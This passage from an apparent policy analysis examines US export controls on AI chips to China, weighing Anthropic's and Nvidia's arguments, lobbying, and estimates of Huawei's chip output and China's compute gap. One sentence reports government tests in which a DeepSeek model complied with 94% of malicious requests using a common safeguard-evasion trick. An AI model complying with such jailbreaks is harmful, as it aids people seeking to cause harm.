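Anthropic supports this step mostly with figures on Huawei, which makes China's best-known AI chips. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed that April, the company calculated that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 1.04 trillion operations per second for each watt of power, half as many as Nvidia's GB200. It also said that only a fifth of Huawei's earlier 910B chips came out of the factory free of defects. The low efficiency matters less than the defects, because Anthropic itself counts cheap and abundant energy among China's strengths, and more energy can't solve a shortage of chips. By May 2026 Anthropic was citing an analysis of the two companies' plans that projected Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

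Critics usually object that the controls push China to build a better chip industry. Ding adds that China may reorganise its supply chains so that future controls no longer hurt it. Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began. That shows China already wanted its own chips, but the controls may still have made Chinese customers much more willing to buy domestic ones.

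Amodei conceded part of the point in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, saying that China would probably catch up on chips over 10 to 15 years. He called this "almost irrelevant", because he expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Much of the argument over chips therefore depends on when AI will settle the balance of power. If it does so by 2030, a strong Chinese chip industry in 2037 comes too late, but if it takes until the late 2030s, the United States may have used up its hold over China's chip supply before it was most useful.

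Anthropic also argues that selling American chips to China could help Huawei, contrary to the claim that such sales keep it weak. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese companies use American chips to meet domestic demand, so Huawei and Alibaba can fill data centres in poorer countries with older Chinese chips.

### Whether a lead makes the world safer

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could get that many chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China's industrial base might then help it pull ahead militarily. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. He wrote that he wanted to prevent Chinese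 military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

Anthropic also worries about repression, because dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and powerful AI could remove that need. Ding agrees that AI surveillance is a serious problem, but he thinks it is a big leap to conclude that authoritarian rule will spread around the world if China keeps pace in AI. He compares that conclusion to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy.

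The argument closest to Anthropic's founding purpose is that stricter controls would give American developers more time to make AI safe. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, neither would dare to slow down. He said that people who oppose AI safety laws because China would overtake a slower America are "absolutely correct". He preferred to keep the American lead by holding China back rather than by going faster, because that leaves more time for care.

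Critics reply that this way of talking makes the race worse. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI that powerful. The critics' worry is reasonable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A Chinese official who believed him would have good reason to spend more, steal models and distrust any American offer to slow down together. Anthropic seems aware of the problem. It warned that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, though it also called the contest for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute".

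Ding doubts that a large American lead would be safer even if China did nothing in response. He cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues of competing AI teams that keep their progress private. Extra teams add to the danger in this model when capability is low but reduce it when capability is higher. Ding also thinks tighter chip controls will damage cooperation on safety. That would be a loss if the two countries ever wanted to use the chips to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

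Amodei replies that the race exists however he describes it. A law can bind every American developer, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. He favoured seeking agreements with Beijing but was sceptical of them, and thought only very strong evidence of danger would make either side stop. Anthropic also has evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

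A lead does give companies more time, but it makes AI safer only if they use that time for safety work, which export controls don't require. The lead also has to be long enough. In May 2026 Anthropic put it at several months or more, so a six-month delay might have used up all of it. In September Amodei tried to address the first problem by calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that another year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he summed up his policy towards China as coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". It is unclear whether Beijing will cooperate on safety while Washington insists on export controls.

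Controls may also matter to people who want AI development to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, discussed a coordinated pause in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### What Anthropic asked for in 2025

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to control the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. The H20 is poor at the first stage of training but good at generating text. That strength had become more important because developers now improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. The government restricted the H20 in April, and Anthropic praised the decision later that month in its submission on the diffusion rule.

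That submission contained two much-repeated numbers. The first was that by 2027 countries limited to older, exportable chips could face training costs ten times higher than those with current ones. Anthropic took the figure from a report by the think tank CNAS and explained it by saying that chips' power doubles about every two years. From 2025 to 2027, that would give a factor of two. Starting from 2020 gives a result closer to ten. Nvidia's A100, from that year, has a total processing performance of 4,992, just above the main export threshold of 4,800, and seven years of doubling every two years gives a factor of about 11. But the comparison leaves out China's own chips. By Anthropic's figures, Huawei's 910C is already 2.5 times as fast as the A100, so a Chinese lab that could get enough of them would face a much smaller cost disadvantage.

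Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a public summary of its submission, also says that chip restrictions make Chinese labs use two to four times as much power as American ones. The submission refers to computing power, not electricity, and quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said Chinese companies needed twice as much for the same results. He reached four times by adding a gap in data efficiency, which is not obviously a result of chip controls. Liang did name the chip embargo as his main constraint, but Amodei had written in January that DeepSeek's resources were not substantially more limited than those of American labs. DeepSeek's experience is therefore weak evidence that the controls had already worked, though they might work once training requires millions of chips.

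Anthropic made three requests about the diffusion rule:

- **More chips for secure countries.** Tier 2 countries with well-protected data centres should be able to change tier or buy more chips. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. They would promise to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote use by China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
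- **A lower threshold for orders without a licence.** Anthropic wanted a limit below 1,700 H100s, which cost about $40 million, but left the exact number to the four members of the End-User Review Committee, a government panel.
- **More money for enforcement.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should get more funding, analysts and monitoring.

In its public summary, Anthropic justifies its second request by describing a loophole in which smugglers make several purchases just under the limit. A smuggler who wanted about 17,000 H100s, worth some $400 million, could not have had one company place ten orders of 1,699 chips, because the limit was annual. The company could have placed one order in December and another in January, but that would have used up its allowance for the second year. To get the chips quickly with one order per company, the smuggler would have needed ten companies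 with no visible common owner, which together would have received 16,990 chips. To detect the scheme, officials would have had to notice from the sellers' notifications that the ten buyers were connected.

A threshold of 500 would have raised the number of front companies needed from 10 to about 34. This would have made the scheme harder to hide but not prevented it, and more legitimate buyers would have had to apply for licences. The request for enforcement money was therefore probably more useful, since investigators can look for common owners at any threshold. Anthropic also described smuggling cases to show that the danger was real, but Nvidia disputed some of the cases.

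In its submission, Anthropic also argued for keeping data centres at home. It warned that foreign subsidies and energy would draw them abroad, just as solar panel and battery production had moved to China. This argument has less to do with safety, and it suits a company that competes for scarce chips. Anthropic also urged the government not to pause the rule while revising it, because Chinese companies would use the delay to stockpile chips. They had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s before the restriction on that chip.

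Anthropic's position on remote access became stricter over the following year. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that he wanted Chinese use of foreign data centres stopped eventually, but that chip sales worried him more. A cloud company can cut off a customer at once, he said, while a buyer who owns the chips can train "model after model". By May 2026, Anthropic was calling both smuggling and foreign data centres loopholes that the government should close.

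### Amodei's campaign in 2026

In January 2026, as the government moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Amodei said in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos that selling the chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026).

The comparison reflects his view that AI will decide military power and that a seller can't take the chips back. But unlike nuclear weapons, which are dangerous on delivery, chips have peaceful uses in places like hospitals and banks. They become a strategic threat only in very large numbers, with skilled engineers and a lot of electricity. Amodei's own essay had put the number in the millions. A limited sale of H200s would bring China closer to that number, which is a serious objection to the policy, but the analogy makes each shipment sound catastrophic.

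The next month Amodei made his case to senators in meetings of a kind that lobbying disclosures usually omit. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* reports that he met Republicans on the Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and then spoke privately with its leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren. She told reporters afterwards that they had discussed AI safety and keeping advanced chips in the United States. She also announced that she and Jim Banks, a Republican, would introduce a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill to bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years.

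Amodei may have strengthened Warren's resolve, but he almost certainly did not start the effort. A House committee had already approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January, and Warren described the new bill as a reworking of the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to give American chip buyers priority. The Republicans were more guarded in public. Thom Tillis spoke about Amodei's views on state AI laws, and Mike Rounds said that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed about sales to China but both wanted the United States to lead in AI.

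In his June essay, Amodei endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act and another pending bill, the MATCH Act, as a good first step towards a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, including safeguards against AI-powered repression. Like the diffusion rule, the plan rewards countries that accept American conditions, but it sets no fixed cap on the chips a trusted country could buy.

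## What does Nvidia argue, and how does it lobby?

Nvidia agrees with Anthropic that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI, but it wants to do this by selling chips instead of withholding them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export controls protect Chinese chipmakers from American competition and do little to hold back Chinese AI. He made a milder case in December 2026, when the Senate Banking Committee questioned him about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the senators that the world's AI should run on American technology, that American buyers should get the best chips first and more of them than buyers in any other country, and that open models help Americans innovate. Unlike his earlier speeches, the statement did not ask outright for sales to China.

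### Leaving the market to Huawei

At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He reasons that customers help a chipmaker improve by paying for its next design and finding faults in its chips and software. If Chinese AI companies could buy from Nvidia, most probably would, and Huawei would have to compete using worse products. Because they can't, Huawei gets money and experience it might not have won in an open market.

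Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* quotes Huang as saying in May 2026 that Huawei had just had a record year, was "flourishing in our absence" and was now competing with American companies abroad. He also doubts that technical limits will hold it back for long. In a public talk transcribed in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he warned against assuming that China can't manufacture.

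Trump officials took Huawei's progress seriously when they decided to allow sales of the H200. A December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) quotes a press report that White House officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The Huawei system uses 384 chips and Nvidia's uses 72, so each Huawei chip did less than a fifth as much work as each Nvidia chip. Huawei had narrowed the gap by connecting more chips, which helps only as long as it can make enough of them.

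Huang's argument is weakest in assuming that China would let Nvidia win. Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, told Congress in January that Xi Jinping had called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors, and that in December Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion in subsidies for the industry. If Beijing will reserve customers for Huawei anyway, Nvidia's chips mostly meet demand that Huawei can't yet meet, so Chinese AI companies get more computing power and Huawei loses few sales. Huang's argument also depends on Huawei being short of customers. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, competition from Nvidia won't hurt it, at least until it has more factories.

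### Keeping developers on American chips

Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that works only with Nvidia's hardware. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting part of the code. Huang has often said that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and he wants them to keep using American chips. If they switched to Huawei, they would improve its software as they worked. The open models they publish might also run best on Huawei's chips, which would give buyers in other countries a reason to choose them.

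In November 2025 Huang told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race. He then said in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that America had to win by "winning developers worldwide". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put the same idea more crudely in July, telling CNBC he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

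Developers plausibly stay with familiar tools, but it is less clear how the United States benefits if they do. Dependent customers give Washington leverage only if it is prepared to cut off their supply, and Nvidia argues that it shouldn't. The United States has also restricted chips, allowed them and restricted them again, so Chinese companies have good reason to prepare for Huawei's chips whatever Nvidia is currently allowed to sell. And if AI settles the balance of power by 2030, as Amodei expects, Chinese developers' loyalty to CUDA in the late 2030s will matter little.

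### Paying for research

Nvidia argues that giving up the Chinese market would weaken American research and strengthen Huawei's. Designing a new generation of chips costs about the same whether Nvidia sells one million of them or ten million, so each extra sale helps pay for the next design.

Nvidia's accounts partly support the first half of this argument. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, China and Hong Kong brought in $17.1 billion, about an eighth of the company's revenue. At its gross margin of about 75%, that left roughly $12.8 billion after production costs, almost the same as the $12.9 billion Nvidia spent on research that year. But its net profit was $72.9 billion. Without the China sales, it would still have had about $60 billion left after paying for all its research, so losing those sales would not have forced it to cut any.

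The loss is smaller still when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell them to other customers. Nvidia has denied that its China sales leave American customers short of chips. If that is right, the sales bring in extra money, but it adds to profits that already far exceed the research budget. The argument is stronger for a smaller chipmaker, or when demand outside China has collapsed.

### Military needs and older chips

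Huang also argues that the controls don't protect the United States from the Chinese military. He told CNN in July 2025 that China's armed forces would avoid American chips because Washington could cut them off at any time. In May 2026, he told Fox Business that China had "more than ample" technology for its national security. That claim is plausible for many military uses. A missile guidance system or a network of surveillance cameras needs far less computing power than a frontier model, and the military can get Huawei's chips before other buyers.

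But if Alibaba fills a data centre with Nvidia chips, the Huawei chips it would otherwise have bought are available to the Chinese army. The army can also use models that a civilian company trained on American chips, so it benefits from those chips without having any itself.

Huang may not be well placed to judge what China's army needs. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he testified under oath that he was not familiar with the military uses of his technology and would defer to the government on them. The committee's Republicans, who want tighter controls, wrote the summary and chose the passages. Two days later, Huang wrote to the Senate that China, like every other global power, "wants access to the most sophisticated AI chips". Both of his statements about China's needs can be true, since a country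 may have enough chips for today's weapons and still want more to train frontier models. But Anthropic is mainly concerned about those models, so Huang's point about existing military systems doesn't answer it.

Finally, Nvidia argues that the United States can safely sell China chips that are no longer the best. If the speed of Nvidia's chips doubles every 1.43 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a three-year-old chip is about a quarter as fast as a new one. The United States would keep the newer chips, and Nvidia could still compete with Huawei. But a buyer that has enough electricity and can connect the chips well can make up much of the difference by ordering four times as many.

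The Next Web quotes Huang as telling reporters in December 2025 that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but also that "we should offer the most competitive chips we can" to China. A chip good enough to take customers from Huawei also helps Chinese companies build better AI. The H20 was weak enough to limit that help, but Chinese buyers lost interest in it. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and about 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance. Nvidia is therefore asking the government to accept faster Chinese AI progress now in return for a weaker Huawei later. That could be a good trade, but it is harder to defend than a claim that the sales are harmless.

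### AMD's position

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, makes the same case less forcefully. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that she understood the need for export controls. She asked for simple rules and warned that countries unable to get American technology would adopt someone else's.

AMD also had a chip for China, the MI308, and estimated that the licence requirement imposed that spring would cost it about $1.5 billion in revenue in 2025. When the government began asking for a share of the revenue from such sales, Su said AMD was ready to pay it. AMD gains little from keeping Chinese developers on CUDA, since its own chips use different software, so Su uses "American technology" more broadly than Huang does.

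AMD has campaigned on a much smaller scale than Nvidia. According to Legis1, it pays one outside firm, Cornerstone, $80,000 a quarter, partly to follow the debates on chip exports to China. AMD also benefits whenever Nvidia wins looser limits, because the chip thresholds apply to both companies.

### Spending and staff

Before 2023 Nvidia rarely spoke publicly about politics and spent little on lobbying, as Fortune (2025) noted when the company attacked the diffusion rule. Legis1 puts its usual spending before the surge at about $350,000 a year. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* reports that it paid two outside firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024, a rate of $640,000 a year. The later figures in the table come from the Revolving Door Project, which criticizes corporate influence on government.

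| Period | Nvidia's disclosed federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About $350,000 |
| 2024 | About $640,000, at the first-quarter rate |
| 2025 | $4.97 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.29 million |

Spending rose nearly eightfold in 2025 and then roughly levelled off. The total is still small compared with what the company has at stake. Nvidia's sales in China brought in $4.97 million about every two and a half hours in its last full year before the H20 restriction. Nvidia also accounted for less than 5% of the $109 million in technology-industry lobbying that Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes.

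Several of Nvidia's new lobbyists were already familiar with export controls. According to Legis1, its in-house team in late 2025 included Stewart Barber, who had represented Intel on export controls, and David Shahoulian, who had worked in the House for more than 12 years. Nvidia also hired two outside firms, first BGR, which assigned five lobbyists, and then Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, which Legis1 says registered ten. They included Nadeam Elshami, a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader, and Edward Royce, a former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee who had sponsored the House bill that led to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

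In June 2026 Nvidia put Bruce Andrews in charge of its government relations. He had held a senior post at the Commerce Department under President Obama and later ran government affairs at Intel (Chowdhry, 2026, *NVIDIA Hires Former Intel Executive Bruce Andrews To Lead Government Affairs*). Nvidia has also formed a political action committee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*. Companies may not give their own money directly to federal candidates, but such a committee can collect voluntary donations, mostly from employees, and give a candidate up to $5,000 per election.

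Huang is probably the company's most effective lobbyist, though most of what he does doesn't count as lobbying under the disclosure law. Fortune (2025) reported that on 3 December 2025 he met President Trump and then met privately with the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. His access to Trump mattered in the decisions on the H20 and H200. In June 2026 he declined to testify at a public hearing of the committee and instead offered senators a tour of Nvidia's headquarters. He later had a private dinner with Senate Republicans. Elizabeth Warren asked in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) whether he had been lobbying to kill chip bills. The meetings are well documented, but outsiders know much less about what he said in them.

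### Tim Teter and the trade association

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has overseen both the company's compliance with export controls and much of its effort to loosen them. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported on 1 December that he had helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million within the Semiconductor Industry Association to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter has long sat on the association's board. Sources told CBS that he spoke with government officials several times a day, and that Lutnick was one of them.

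The $10 million in the headline is the association's lobbying spending, which its members, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, fund jointly through their dues. It therefore doesn't belong with the spending in the table above. The Revolving Door Project puts the association's federal lobbying at $1.82 million in 2025. At that rate, $10.5 million would last nearly six years, so the CBS total probably covers several years or includes costs outside the federal reports. The association also lobbies on research funding and supply chains, so it is hard to say how much of its spending concerned China. Teter's seat on the board gave Nvidia influence over how the association used other companies' money, but those companies wanted Chinese customers too.

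Teter described a more direct kind of influence in his testimony the next day. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sent him draft national security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and combined their edits into one position. He then presented it to officials from several agencies on a call that Kessler had asked him to join.

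A government that wants a sale to go ahead has some reason to ask whether buyers can meet its terms, but Kessler was consulting the companies the conditions would restrict, through a seller that would earn more if those conditions were loose. The public, including companies and researchers who opposed the sales, had no chance to comment on the draft. The same committee summary says that when members asked about suspected smuggling fronts among the proposed intermediaries, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. If he meant that seriously, he was dismissing one of the main reasons for the conditions, which was to keep the chips from the Chinese military.

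### Doomers, China hawks and the quarrel with Amodei

Nvidia has often answered its critics by questioning their motives. In September 2025, while opposing the GAIN AI Act, it called the diffusion rule a policy based on "doomer science fiction" and accused pundits of feeding Congress fake news about chip shortages. "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who think AI may cause a catastrophe. That month Huang also told the BG2 podcast that people proud to be called China hawks should treat the label as a "badge of shame". Many supporters of chip controls don't fit either description. Some Republicans who want to keep chips from China are enthusiastic about AI, and some people who fear AI want more cooperation with Beijing.

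Huang's dispute with Amodei became personal in June 2025. Amodei had just predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Asked about this at the VivaTech conference in Paris, Huang said, "I pretty much disagree with almost everything he says." He said Amodei thought AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that developers make AI safe by working in the open. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said only his company should build AI, and pointed out that he had asked for transparency rules for every AI developer, including Anthropic.

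Amodei himself responded on the *Big Technology Podcast* that summer, calling the claim that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie" he had ever heard. He said being called a doomer made him angry, because his father had died of an illness that became much more treatable a few years later, and he understood the benefits of faster progress. Nvidia responded by accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company shapes to keep out competitors.

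Huang misdescribed what Amodei had proposed, though he was right that regulation can favour a company that already has the money and lawyers to comply. A monopoly for Anthropic and the future of office jobs also have little to do with whether China should get Nvidia's chips. Despite the quarrel, Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, two months before Amodei's remark about North Korea.

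### Outside groups

Supporters of the controls also spend money on politics. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safeguards and export controls on chips. That was about four times what Nvidia disclosed spending on lobbying in all of 2025, although the group works on AI regulation generally, not just chips.

Philanthropists who worry about AI have also paid for research on chip controls. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, gave $55 million to help found Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, and researchers there later made an influential case for restricting chipmaking equipment. The grants are public, but they don't show that a donor dictated anyone's conclusions, though opponents sometimes claim that such donors direct a coordinated campaign. Donors also tend to choose researchers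 who already agree with them, as chip companies do when they fund trade associations.

### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia says it follows the law and leaves policy to the government. In his December 2026 statement to the Senate, Huang wrote that he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. He described a global compliance team, a new chief compliance officer, and software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. The company has also created a board committee on national security and export controls. Huang acknowledged that no company could stop smuggling alone. In his interview with House members two days earlier, he accepted the need for strong licensing rules, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The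 two chairmen still accused him of "willful blindness" about his part in national security.

Huang's tone had changed as well. Nvidia had accused its opponents of science fiction, but he now described them as taking part in "earnest policy debates". He said he had devoted himself to engineering and "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". This may be true of the risk from smugglers and spies, but it is harder to accept of the company as a whole, which had spent almost two years telling two administrations that its sales would decide whether the United States or China led the world in AI.

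Huang's second principle, that Americans should get the best chips first, is also close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required. Nvidia opposed the bill, arguing that American customers already came first.

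## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI or helped Huawei?

The controls have probably done both. China has far less computing power than the United States, and its developers say the shortage holds them back, but their best models are only about six to nine months behind. Huawei has gained customers that Nvidia lost in China, but it can't make enough chips to supply them. It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, because China was already trying to replace American chips before 2022 and many restricted chips reached Chinese users anyway.

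### Computing power

Analysts often compare AI chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 0.76 H100-equivalents. Like TPP, the measure leaves out memory. It also leaves out software, so it probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform, since Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

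Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the site's computing capacity. They worked out how much power the buildings could draw from the size and number of the cooling units, then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before that building opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. The estimate for Horinger has a wide range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

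The gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between these two sites. *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's, while Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine times. Such totals depend partly on whether they include chips that Chinese companies use abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the computing power that China rents from foreign clouds at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 12 times Horinger's capacity. A forecast that it would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027 predates the November rule on remote access.

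The estimates differ, but all of them give the United States a very large lead. This is the best-supported of Anthropic's claims about China.

### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese labs needed about a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They caught up much faster on reasoning models, the next big advance. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released the comparable R1 four months later. That spring, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models within the year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in chips. It was right about chips but overestimated China's progress on models. Anthropic still put the gap at several months in May 2026, and Wang put it at six to nine months in November.

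In some recent estimates, the American lead is growing. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describes it as growing from between three and six months to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit. Both wrote within weeks of the new limits on remote access, too soon for those limits to have affected any finished model, so their figures are better read as forecasts.

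Gaps measured in months are also hard to compare over time. If AI progress speeds up, a six-month gap represents a larger difference in ability than it did before. Estimates based on public models also leave out anything a lab has built but not released.

There is good evidence that the gap between US and Chinese AI shrank from 2023 to early 2025, despite the controls, and only weak evidence that it has grown since. That counts against the claim that the controls quickly crippled Chinese AI. But the early controls were loose. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

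### What Chinese developers say

Other Chinese executives have since complained about a lack of chips, as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did. In January 2026, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that they were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the lab behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

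Chinese developers' behaviour fits their complaints of a chip shortage. They have rented a huge amount of computing power abroad, although it was plain that Washington might cut it off. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expected them to keep training on Western chips whenever they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The developers do have reasons to exaggerate the shortage. Blaming chips gives a lab an excuse for a weak model, and complaining may help it get more chips from Beijing.

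Some Chinese companies are already training on domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible, along with leaked remarks in which Liang compared Huawei's hardware with Nvidia's GB300. A successful run of that size would show that Chinese chips can train a large model, but not that they can do it as cheaply or as well as Nvidia's.

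Huang's May 2026 statement that China had "all the chips they need" is therefore very hard to believe, at least about the country's leading AI labs.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei is growing quickly from a low base. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarise a longer study by Epoch AI, which produced these estimates:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
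| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average per chip in 2026, in H100s | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei thus makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, that figure would be only 6%.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100 and is slower on paper than the older 910C. TSMC made many of the 910C's processor dies, but Huawei now has to rely much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, whose process is less advanced. A single defect can ruin a whole die, so Huawei probably went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950 to get more working ones.

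Memory is an even tighter limit for now. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies on top of each other and placing the stack beside the processor. Epoch estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 get their memory from these sources:

- **Slower ordinary memory:** 750,000 chips.
- **Samsung HBM that Huawei stockpiled, plus HBM smuggled in 2025:** 430,000 chips.
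- **Chinese-made HBM:** 240,000 chips.
- **More smuggled HBM:** 80,000 chips.

Only about one in six of Huawei's AI chips contains Chinese HBM. Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM will probably run out this year, and if it then has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The 750,000 chips with slower memory are still useful. Huawei designed them for prefill, when a model reads the user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed than generating the answer does. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Ascend 950s already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. The chips' design makes that statement credible. DeepSeek did not say what share of traffic they handle, and answering users is an easier task than training a frontier model, but running queries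 on Huawei chips frees Nvidia chips for other work.

Epoch expects Chinese memory output to grow fast, cutting Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. By then, weak processors will hold Huawei back more than memory will. American-led controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking its circuits vertically, but not before 2030. Epoch thinks Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then.

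Some supporters of the controls overstate how far Huawei trails Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch's figures, a hundredfold increase would give Huawei 88 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly four times what Nvidia will sell in 2026. The Council's more useful estimate is that legal sales of three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same processor as an H100, so three million would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate.

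### Nvidia's sales and market share

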